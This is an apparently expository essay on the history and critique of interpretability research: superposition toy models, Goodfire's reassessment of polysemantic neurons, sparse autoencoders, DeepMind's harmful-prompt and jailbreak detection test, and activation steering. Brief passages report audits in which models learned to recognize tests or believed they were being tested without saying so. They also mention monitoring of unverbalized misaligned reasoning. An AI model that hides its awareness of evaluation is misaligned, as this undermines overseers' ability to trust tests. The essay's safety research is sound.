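Elhage and colleagues write near the start of their paper that superposition "isn't a novel idea". They knew of no unambiguous demonstration that it happens in a neural network, though, and they set out to provide one. To recognize superposition they needed to know the true features in advance, so they invented the data. Each input *x* is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into a shorter one, *h*, and then reconstruct it:

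*h* = *Wx*,  *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Each column of *W* is the direction the network assigns to one feature. Multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ measures how far *h* extends along each direction, *b* is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the squared difference between *x* and *x*′.

With three equally important, equally rare features and two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. The directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each 120 degrees from the others. Since the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, a feature that is fully on makes each of the others read −0.5. This unwanted reading is called interference. With no offset, the network handles three typical inputs as follows:

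| Input | Reading before ReLU | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

When one feature is on, the interference is negative and ReLU removes all of it. When two are on, each reduces the other's reading to half its true value, and ReLU doesn't correct this because the readings are still positive. When all three are on, they cancel out.

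Whether the triangle is worth using depends on how often features occur together. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess the average value of the third. Suppose each feature is fully on with probability *p* and otherwise off. The triangle's average error is then 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³, and the alternative's is *p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.1, the triangle's error is 0.0165 and the alternative's is 0.09. When *p* is 0.5, the errors are 0.56 and 0.25. They are equal when *p* is one third, so the better strategy changes abruptly there.

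Elhage and colleagues found abrupt changes of this kind in trained networks, which they call phase changes. They trained one network to represent 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. When the features were common, it kept the five most important and ignored the rest, as a network without ReLU always does. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them by letting them overlap. The overlaps appeared first among the less important features and only gradually reached the most important ones.

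They also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature receives, by dividing the squared length of its direction by the sum of its squared overlaps with every feature, including itself. For each feature in the triangle, this is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so the three features together use up the two dimensions. In larger networks, the fractions clustered at a few values that match regular shapes, such as 3/4 for a tetrahedron and 2/5 for a pentagon.

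Two outside researchers commented on the paper after repeating parts of it. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced many of the plots and found that the phase changes look quite different with activation functions other than ReLU. Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly and found an arrangement the paper had missed, in which both features point the same way and the network can't distinguish them.

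The mathematics was not new either. The established field of compressed sensing studies when a list that is mostly zeros can be recovered from fewer numbers. Elhage and colleagues describe their network as solving a similar problem with weaker tools, and they use a theorem from that field to put an upper limit on how many features can fit. They contributed the finding that ordinary training produces superposition under stated conditions, and a theory of when this happens.

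That theory also distinguishes superposition from entanglement. It predicts that common features get their own dimensions and rare ones share dimensions. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" throughout the paper would lose this prediction, so superposition is more than a new name for entanglement. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

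### The argument under Casper's post

Several readers disagreed with Casper. One thought it normal for two groups to work on the same idea under different names, and often helpful because each group sees the idea slightly differently. The commenter added that separate names can mark separate interpretations even when the formal content is the same. Because anyone can find an earlier discussion of a paper's general idea in hindsight, the commenter asked whether Casper had an older paper on entanglement that made the same points as Anthropic's and included very similar experiments.

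Casper didn't name one. He answered that he objected less to missing citations than to a separate line of research that caused confusion and repeated work. He said the difference in terminology had confused and limited him. He also thought that disentanglement researchers had produced useful methods for building interpretable networks while the safety community had not, and he asked what anyone had gained from the second vocabulary in this case.

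The commenter replied that there are two different situations. In the first, groups within one community use different terms but still read each other's work, which is harmless. In the second, a group is cut off and wastes effort because of it. To show the second, a critic should point to a result that someone claimed as new but an earlier paper already contained, or to a real case of avoidable confusion.

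Casper's post comes closest to meeting that standard, with a different example. In 2022 Anthropic published the softmax linear unit, an activation function that makes neurons in a layer compete so that each responds to fewer things. Casper pointed out that such competition was already a known way to reduce entanglement, that the image model AlexNet had used a form of it in 2012, and that Anthropic's paper said little about this history. Anyone can check his complaint because he compared one mechanism with another.

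A second critic defended reframing in general, arguing that an old idea in new words can act as a shortcut because people don't work out every consequence of what they know or absorb all the evidence they see. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive, but said this didn't show that it had been productive here.

The commenter has the stronger argument about the toy model. Nobody in the thread produced an earlier demonstration, and Casper said that the paper discussed related work much more thoroughly than the articles of 2017 and 2020 had. His complaint is stronger against those articles. A newcomer who read about polysemantic neurons in 2020 would have had little reason to look up the research on disentanglement, which was then much larger. Casper's evidence that this did harm was mostly his own experience, but a later result makes the omission look more harmful.

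### Goodfire's second look at the evidence

Olah's 2020 article based its case for superposition on a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier that early mechanistic interpretability researchers studied closely. One layer had a neuron that detected cars, but in the next layer the car feature seemed to spread across neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and his co-author Nick Cammarata, who had found the circuit together in 2019, concluded that the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons for later layers to read.

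In October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, withdrew that conclusion in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. No later neuron reads the supposed combination, so no car was hidden there. He calls the pattern ordinary generalization and composition. It was the only such circuit that he and Olah published, and he knows of no others. He also now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that the two share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

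The researchers who first studied InceptionV1 could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames weak tools for examining the late layers and flaws in the architecture that made those layers overflow. He also retrained the network using architectural improvements that engineers have since found for training deep networks. With the same model size and training data, he judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

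This result shows that illegible neurons are avoidable, at least in this kind of model. It can't by itself show why the old ones were illegible, because the improved network is a different one. Two other experiments address the cause more directly. Cammarata retrained the original architecture, followed its least legible neurons as they developed, and found that they spread into neighboring concepts instead of arbitrary ones. He calls this recursive generalization. In a language model, for example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things.

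He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks cope with a shortage of neurons by superposition, individual neurons in the small versions should have combined unrelated things. He reports that they covered broader concepts instead. For example, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This is a good test because the two explanations predict different outcomes. The basic toy model could not have predicted this result, since its features are all independent and so none are more closely related than others.

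Cammarata's figures for language models are more tentative. A neuron in a modern language model can be positive or negative, and he counts the two signs, or "poles", separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from cleaner neurons. Cammarata says the percentages depend on what counts as one thing, and he calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

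Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### What the replies dispute

The essay drew objections within days. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of what happens inside a leading model is understood. Neel Nanda thought the essay stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Hilton's objection and Cammarata's estimate can both be right, because someone may know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions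 of them produce an answer.

In November Goodfire published more systematic evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including McGrath, who had checked the toy model in 2022, studied one language model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sends each piece of text to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that far outweighed the rest. A second model, given a short description of a neuron, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. The comparison passages were random text, which made the test easier than telling apart two passages on similar subjects.

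Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but they use a different test from the older work. Earlier researchers checked whether the texts that activate a neuron resemble one another, while Tigges and colleagues look mainly at what the neuron does for the rest of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that looks polysemantic because it responds to questions about both password cracking and the Gospels. In both cases it pushes the model toward the word "John", for the tool John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. "Polysemantic" may therefore have become a jingle, one word for two different properties, since a neuron can respond to unrelated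 inputs and still have a single effect on the output.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each piece of text rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Goodfire tested, Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active expert untouched. If that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 8%. These figures measure how many neurons a reader would have to follow. The group has not yet published its test of whether 90% of those neurons have one main job.

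The choice of text may also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts the Goodfire results are based on, and whether the results hold for gibberish, for patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and for attempts to break its safety training. Safety researchers care most about unexpected behavior, and neurons that are easy to interpret on ordinary text may be harder to interpret when a model behaves unexpectedly.

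Superposition may still exist elsewhere in a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Goodfire about neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. She argues that compression is much more necessary there, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The residual stream starts out as word vectors, which is where Arora proposed superposition in 2016. If Linsefors is right, Arora's version of the idea still stands, and the Circuits researchers were mistaken to extend it to neurons. Hewitt (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. After training a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks depending on the vector's length, Hewitt doubts that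 features are directions at all.

### The cost of a misread example

According to Cammarata, MI researchers began by studying a network's own neurons, then turned to training second models to untangle them because the neurons looked hopeless. If he is right, some of that effort went into a problem that better architectures were already reducing. But Tigges and colleagues cite a steady series of papers on neurons from 2021 onward. The toy model's results also don't depend on the car circuit, and they still show that superposition can arise when features are rare enough, but the reinterpretation removes a reason to believe that real image models had met those conditions.

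The vocabulary may have made the error harder to notice. "Polysemantic" describes what a researcher sees, and "superposition" explains it. When people use the two interchangeably, every confusing neuron seems to confirm the explanation, and nobody sees a need for a second circuit. Casper's post treats both words as equivalent to the older term "entanglement", so it would not have exposed the error either. The older term was safer only because it doesn't imply a cause. Superposition came with a prediction about what happens when a network is short of neurons, which Cammarata could test by training smaller networks.

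Casper's post has aged better where it asks why safety researchers did so little work on training networks to be interpretable. Much of the disentanglement literature is about this, and he urged them to borrow its methods. Cammarata's cleanest result also came from changing the network's architecture and retraining it. The engineers who designed those changes were trying to improve performance and made the neurons clearer by accident, so we can't say that reading about disentanglement would have led anyone to them. But researchers who thought of the problem as entanglement would have had a large literature that gave them reason to try changing the network, while those who learned it as superposition mostly tried to decode the network they had.

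## Sparse autoencoders and thirty years of dictionary learning

Researchers who tried to decode existing networks mostly used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Undoing superposition requires recovering the overlapping directions from the activations. Neuroscientists and statisticians had worked on this kind of problem, which they called dictionary learning, since the 1990s. The goal is to find a set of directions (the dictionary) such that each data point is roughly a sum of a few of them.

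### The shared objective

Write *h* for an activation, *d*₁ to *dₖ* for the directions in the dictionary, and *z*₁ to *zₖ* for the amount of each direction in *h*. Dictionary learning looks for directions and amounts that make this cost small across the whole data set:

|*h* − (*z*₁*d*₁ + … + *zₖdₖ*)|² + λ(|*z*₁| + … + |*zₖ*|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the size of the coefficients *z*, with weight λ. Some versions penalize the number of nonzero coefficients instead.

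Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). There are two simple ways to build the activation (0.6, 0.8). One uses 0.6 of the first direction and 0.8 of the second, and the other uses 1 of the third. Both have zero reconstruction error, but the coefficients add up to 1.4 in one case and 1 in the other, so the penalty is lower for the third direction alone. The claim that the method finds meaningful parts depends on this preference, and so on the assumption that only a few of the real causes are present at any one time.

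In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field used this objective, with a choice of penalties, on small patches of nature photographs. They wanted to explain why some cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular positions and angles. For each patch, they held the dictionary fixed and adjusted the coefficients until the objective stopped falling. They then changed the dictionary slightly and repeated the process. The resulting dictionary consisted mostly of short edges much like the ones these cells respond to.

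An SAE keeps the objective but replaces the search with a trained encoder. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form, which without an optional function on the output is

*z* = *f*(*Wₑh* + *bₑ*),  *ĥ* = *W_d z* + *b_d*.

The columns of *W_d* are the dictionary, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, and *f* usually replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *z* is much longer than *h*, but most of its entries are zero for any given input. Researchers call the entries of *z* latents.

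### What the encoder gains and loses

The encoder's main advantage is speed. It computes the coefficients for each activation with one matrix multiplication, whereas Olshausen and Field's method had to search for them, so researchers can train it on billions of activations. They can also run it inside a working model, change a coefficient and see how the model's output changes.

The disadvantage is that one multiplication sometimes can't find the right answer. In the example above, suppose the encoder has to output the true strength of the third direction, whether that is 1 or 0.01. This requires an offset of zero. The output for the third direction must also be zero when the input is (1, 0) or (0, 1), so neither of its two weights can be positive. But both entries of (0.6, 0.8) are positive, so multiplying them by these weights can't give a positive result, and the encoder never detects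 the third direction.

A compromise uses weights of 3 and 4 and an offset of −4. At full strength the reading is 1.8 + 3.2 − 4 = 1, which is correct. The encoder also still outputs zero for (1, 0) and (0, 1). At half strength the reading is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, which *f* turns into zero, so the encoder misses a direction that a search would have found.

In their 2023 paper on SAEs, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave a reason to prefer the weaker method: a powerful search might recover features that the model itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder resembles the layers of a language model, so the features it can find are closer to those the model can use. This is a substantive argument about the method's purpose, and researchers who had earlier applied dictionary learning to images had no reason to consider it.

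The encoder was not new. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained a network to approximate the search for sparse coefficients in a few fixed steps. In 2013 Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey described an autoencoder that keeps only its *k* largest coefficients. OpenAI researchers used this version on GPT-4 in 2024.

### From word vectors to transformers

Researchers in natural language processing took up dictionary learning well before 2023. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues converted ordinary word vectors into longer, sparser ones with the same kind of objective. To test whether people could understand the new coordinates, they showed annotators several words that scored high on a coordinate and one word that didn't, and asked which was the odd one out. Annotators chose correctly more often with the sparse vectors than with the originals. The sparse vectors also generally beat the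 originals on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence.

In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues replaced the search with a trained encoder in SPINE, a sparse autoencoder for word vectors. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues worked with the activations of a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, but found the coefficients by search. Their dictionary included directions for particular senses of a word and for patterns that span a sentence. Two of the co-authors, Olshausen and LeCun, had developed the older methods and helped apply them to language models two years before SAEs became popular.

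| Work | Data | How it finds the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Image patches | Search for each input |
| Faruqui and colleagues, 2015 | Word vectors | Search for each word |
| Subramanian and colleagues, 2018 | Word vectors | Trained encoder |
| Yun and colleagues, 2021 | Transformer activations | Search for each input |
| Cunningham and colleagues; Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Transformer activations | Trained encoder |

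Lee Sharkey and colleagues had already described the combination in the last row in a forum report of December 2022, where they tried it mainly on artificial data. Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and colleagues developed it in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They cite Yun's study and say that the 2022 report motivated their work. Bricken and colleagues published their paper a few weeks later. They also cite Yun, acknowledge a large body of earlier dictionary learning, and note that Cunningham's group had investigated the same approach independently, which makes this a multiple in Merton's sense.

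Neither paper hid the method's age, but newcomers could still miss it. The suggested reading on the LessWrong forum's introductory page, *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, starts with Bricken's paper and the 2022 report. Someone who started there would have to follow the references to learn that the method had a history.

### What was new in 2023

Cunningham's paper presents SAEs as a scalable way of "disentangling language model network features from superposition", a phrase that combines the older community's verb "disentangling" with the newer one's noun "superposition". The paper doesn't claim a new objective. Most of its contribution is evidence that the directions SAEs find are useful for studying a language model.

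Some of that evidence was about interpretability. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe what activates each feature, then tested how well the description predicted the feature's activations on other text. SAE features scored better than neurons or the directions from principal component analysis. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons and had a person rate the interpretability of neurons and features out of 14. Cammarata recalls that the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

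Faruqui's odd-one-out test had already shown that people could interpret sparse coordinates, so the new part was interpreting features inside a language model, and doing so automatically for large numbers of them. Automatic scores can mislead, though. DeepMind researchers later described an extreme case in which an SAE has 100,000 latents, of which 99,000 each respond to one particular pair of words and the other 1,000 reproduce the rest of the activation in a way no one can understand. The average score would be excellent, although almost everything the SAE captures would pass through those 1,000 latents. The researchers recommend weighting each latent in proportion to how often it is active.

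The causal tests were a bigger step. A word vector doesn't compute anything, so Faruqui and Subramanian had nothing to intervene on, and Yun mostly examined the texts that activated each direction. Cunningham and colleagues patched features in a model choosing which person's name completes a sentence, and changed its answer with fewer patches than principal components required. Bricken and colleagues forced on a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, and the model began to produce base64-like strings.

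Both groups also had a new purpose. Olshausen and Field had wanted to explain the visual cortex, and Faruqui had wanted better word vectors. Cunningham's paper describes an ambition called "enumerative safety", which would use a complete list of a model's features to guarantee that the model won't do something dangerous, such as deceive people. The new purpose passes the test for conceptual novelty, since it led people to run experiments they had no reason to run on word vectors. It also set a much higher standard, because a partial dictionary is enough to improve word vectors but not to support such a guarantee.

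In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the public was using, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. In response, one reader objected that much cheaper experiments, including earlier work on probes, had already shown just as convincingly that models have directions for such abstract concepts. Another agreed but said that half a dozen small studies had not convinced people outside the field, who changed their minds after this one. The two disagreed more about the audience than about the facts. Specialists learned little from the result about whether such directions exist, but it did show that the method still worked on a large commercial model.

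### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that the dictionaries were far from complete. He noted that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction of them usually makes the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had made the damage look small by reporting the rise in prediction error on an ordinary scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model take the most computing power.

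An incomplete dictionary could still be useful. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They expected an ordinary linear probe to do well on prompts similar to its training prompts, but the SAE to have an advantage on unfamiliar ones. They reasoned that a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

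They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful prompts came from a standard safety benchmark and the harmless ones from a set of ordinary instructions. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's safety training. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that hadn't appeared in training.

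On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data well. A combination of about 20 latents could, and it also did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

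Another comparison helps explain why. The researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. Its score was only 0.0018 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, where it ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. The reconstructions had lost information that mattered mostly when the prompts changed, and a test on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed the loss.

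SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one latent separated the two classes very well and seemed to detect question marks. The researchers checked the prompts and found that only the harmless ones included questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. The comparison therefore understates what SAEs contributed, although Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in their own data by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

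Kantamneni's group had compared SAEs with probes on many more data sets, and the SAEs rarely did better. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they were repeatedly fooled by promising results for SAEs, and that the advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong baseline. They had wanted SAEs to do better, which makes their finding more convincing. For steering, simpler methods also did better on a benchmark called AxBench, though *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions a later paper that, according to its title, shows SAEs can outperform those methods.

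It isn't clear what the DeepMind result shows about SAEs in general. One reader argued that the experiment really tested whether a classifier generalizes better when it relies on a few sensible concepts, which could be false even if SAEs worked perfectly. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal dictionary wouldn't help. They put more weight on the overall pattern, arguing that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat a good baseline. The team made SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it, but still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behavior.

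### Were the weaknesses foreseeable?

One forum critic called the failure of these features unsurprising and asked why researchers outside mechanistic interpretability got so little attention. The complaint is fair only where an earlier result predicted a particular weakness, as happened in at least three cases.

One is shrinkage, in which the penalty makes coefficients too small. In the example with three directions, suppose λ is 0.2 and the activation is exactly the third direction. The correct coefficient of 1 gives no reconstruction error and a penalty of 0.2, for a total of 0.2. A coefficient of 0.9 gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a lower total of 0.19. Statisticians knew about shrinkage from the lasso, a regression method with the same penalty that Robert Tibshirani published in 1996, and Jianqing Fan and Runze Li proposed an alternative penalty in 2001 to avoid it.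 *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reduced the bias in SAEs by separating the choice of directions from the estimate of each one's strength.

SAE features also vary between training runs. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two SAEs trained on the same activations of a Llama model, differing only in their random starting point, shared about 30% of their features. A complete list of the model's features should not depend on the starting point. Research on disentanglement had already given a reason to expect this instability. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can recover the true factors from unlabeled data without extra assumptions. They also trained over 12,000 models and found that random starting points and training settings mattered more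 than the choice of method. Sparsity is an extra assumption, so their theorem doesn't rule out SAEs, but a reader of their paper would have compared several training runs early on.

The last is that SAEs can seem to work on networks that have learned nothing. Thomas Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that SAE features from a language model with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those from a trained one. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps barely changed when they randomized an image model's weights, and they recommended randomizing weights as a routine check. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made the point more generally in 2017 by using neuroscience methods to study a microprocessor running video games. They found transistors that only one game needed, though an engineer would not say that those transistors were "for" that game.

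These three complaints can be checked without a large model. Training an SAE twice, or running it on a random network, takes little compute on a small model, and the shrinkage calculation needs no model at all. The usual reply, that nobody could know whether SAEs would be useful without trying them on large models, is therefore a weak defense against them.

The reply is much stronger for the downstream results. Faruqui's sparse word vectors, the closest earlier evidence, had generally beaten the original vectors on practical tasks, so someone who knew the dictionary-learning literature well would have had more reason to expect SAEs to help. The DeepMind team knew the method as well as anyone, yet it put on record both its main predictions and its surprise at the result. A negative result from a tiny model in 2023 would also have convinced few people, since the obvious answer was that a larger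 dictionary would fix it. Researchers could still have followed Faruqui's paper in testing the new representation against the old one on ordinary tasks. The best-known SAE papers instead compared their features mostly with neurons and other unsupervised directions, which were easier to beat than a trained probe.

### Where SAEs stand in late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey writes that the team's main focus had been a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved toward work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. One reason is that newer models can solve more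 problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring their written reasoning is becoming less reliable.

This is a retreat from the goal that made SAEs seem so important, but not necessarily a judgment of SAEs themselves. Lindsey justifies the change by the urgency of current safety work, while Smith and colleagues based theirs on disappointing experiments. Both teams now judge interpretability by its results on practical problems. Neel Nanda describes the DeepMind team's move in this direction in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

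Researchers still use SAEs in audits, where they are looking for something unexpected and have no labeled examples to train a probe on. When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it compared SAE features from different stages of training and found that some related to fake or suspicious content had become more active, a sign that the model was learning to recognize tests. In a June 2026 note in *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic calls SAEs "a valuable tool" and describes a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites uses including removing knowledge from models, filtering training data and improving search.

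Individual neurons, which need no extra training or labels, are now an alternative to SAEs even for this exploratory work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, though they were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Anyone who recommends an SAE for an audit now has to show that it finds things the neurons don't.

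Another competitor also uses an autoencoder, but its intermediate representation is text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. As with dictionary learning, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the explanation to be true, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

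## Activation steering and representation engineering

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of directions that people then have to interpret. A researcher who already knows which concept matters, such as honesty, can instead look for a direction that represents it. Measuring how far an activation extends along that direction is called reading, and adding the direction to the activations while the model runs is called steering. In 2022 and 2023, several groups used these techniques in language models under names such as "steering vectors", "activation engineering" and "representation engineering". Many of their methods amount to subtracting one activation, or one average activation, from another.

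### Word arithmetic and learned vectors

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that adding and subtracting word vectors could solve some analogies. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "man", (3, 0) for "woman" and (1, 2) for "king". Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives (2, 0), and adding that to "king" gives (3, 2), which should be close to the vector for "queen". We can therefore use the difference between two examples to change a third.

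Researchers soon did the same with images. By 2016 they could make a generated face smile by shifting a model's activations along a direction for smiling. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) also describes a 2017 study by Upchurch and colleagues that edited images by moving their activations along the line from images without an attribute to images with it.

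The first versions for language models needed more computation. In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues used a classifier for each attribute, such as positive sentiment, to adjust the model's activations as it wrote. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues left the model unchanged and used gradient descent to search for what they called a "steering vector", which, when added to the model's activations, would make it produce a chosen sentence. The model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, but each new vector required another search.

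### Activation Addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, replaced the search with a subtraction. Their method, Activation Addition, has four steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the desired property, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Run the model on each and save its activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the second set from the first and multiply the result by a chosen strength.
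4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result to the activations at that layer near the start of the prompt, and let the model continue.

If the activations are (3, 1) for "Love" and (1, 2) for "Hate", the difference is (2, −1). At strength 3, the researcher adds (6, −3). With a vector like this, a model completed "I hate you because" by calling the person beautiful, where it would otherwise have insulted them. With a vector made from the word "weddings", GPT-2-XL used wedding-related words in over 90% of its continuations, compared with about 2% normally.

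When the team first described the method on a forum in 2023, they wrote that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to their activations. They claimed only to be the first to do so without optimization, meaning without training or searching for the vector. They had also dropped their original name for the method, "algebraic value editing", because they agreed with a reader that it was pretentious to talk about editing a model's values when nobody knows what those are.

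This is an unusually clear claim of method novelty, and one earlier example would refute it. The claim covers only language models, since subtraction had worked for word vectors and images years before. Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method, inference-time intervention, in 2023. They trained linear probes to find the attention heads whose activations differed between true and false statements, then steered those heads toward truth. Their method needed dozens of examples, while Activation Addition could work with two.

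Removing the search also changed what people tried, because a new vector now took seconds to compute. The team had tried for about an hour to make a vector for speaking French and failed. A reader of the forum post then got one working in a small version of GPT-2 by adding up 56 vectors from sentences that switched from English to French. The output looked like French but made little sense, though the small model also wrote poor French without steering. Another reader compared "Love" alone with "Love" minus "Hate" in a blind test and found almost no difference, although the team's early tests had favored using a pair.

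The performance claims held up less well than the novelty claim, which survived because it never depended on the method being the best. In a version from October 2024, Turner and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results for reducing toxic text and for turning negative sentiment positive. They withdrew this claim in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), a later version with new comparisons. On one standard set of prompts, Activation Addition reduced the average toxicity score from 0.127 to 0.101, while the best alternative reached 0.090. On posts from the online board /pol/, it reduced the score only from 0.323 to 0.305 and made the text much less fluent, while the best alternative reached 0.205. Activation Addition still beat an ordinary prompt at reversing the sentiment of film reviews.

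### Reading and control as one field

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) combined reading and steering in *Representation Engineering*. They called steering "control" and presented the combination as an "emerging area". They took their framing from neuroscience, where one school explains thought through individual neurons and their connections, and another through patterns of activity across many neurons. They compared the first school to mechanistic interpretability and wanted to apply the second school's approach to language models.

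They wrote that this second view "currently has no analogue in machine learning". That is hard to accept because their own discussion of related work cites linear probes, research from 2017 and 2018 on directions for concepts, and Activation Addition. A narrower claim, that few people had organized AI safety research around this view, would have been easier to defend. The Center for AI Safety, where many of the authors worked, also presents the work as "an exciting and new approach" on its page *Representation Engineering*.

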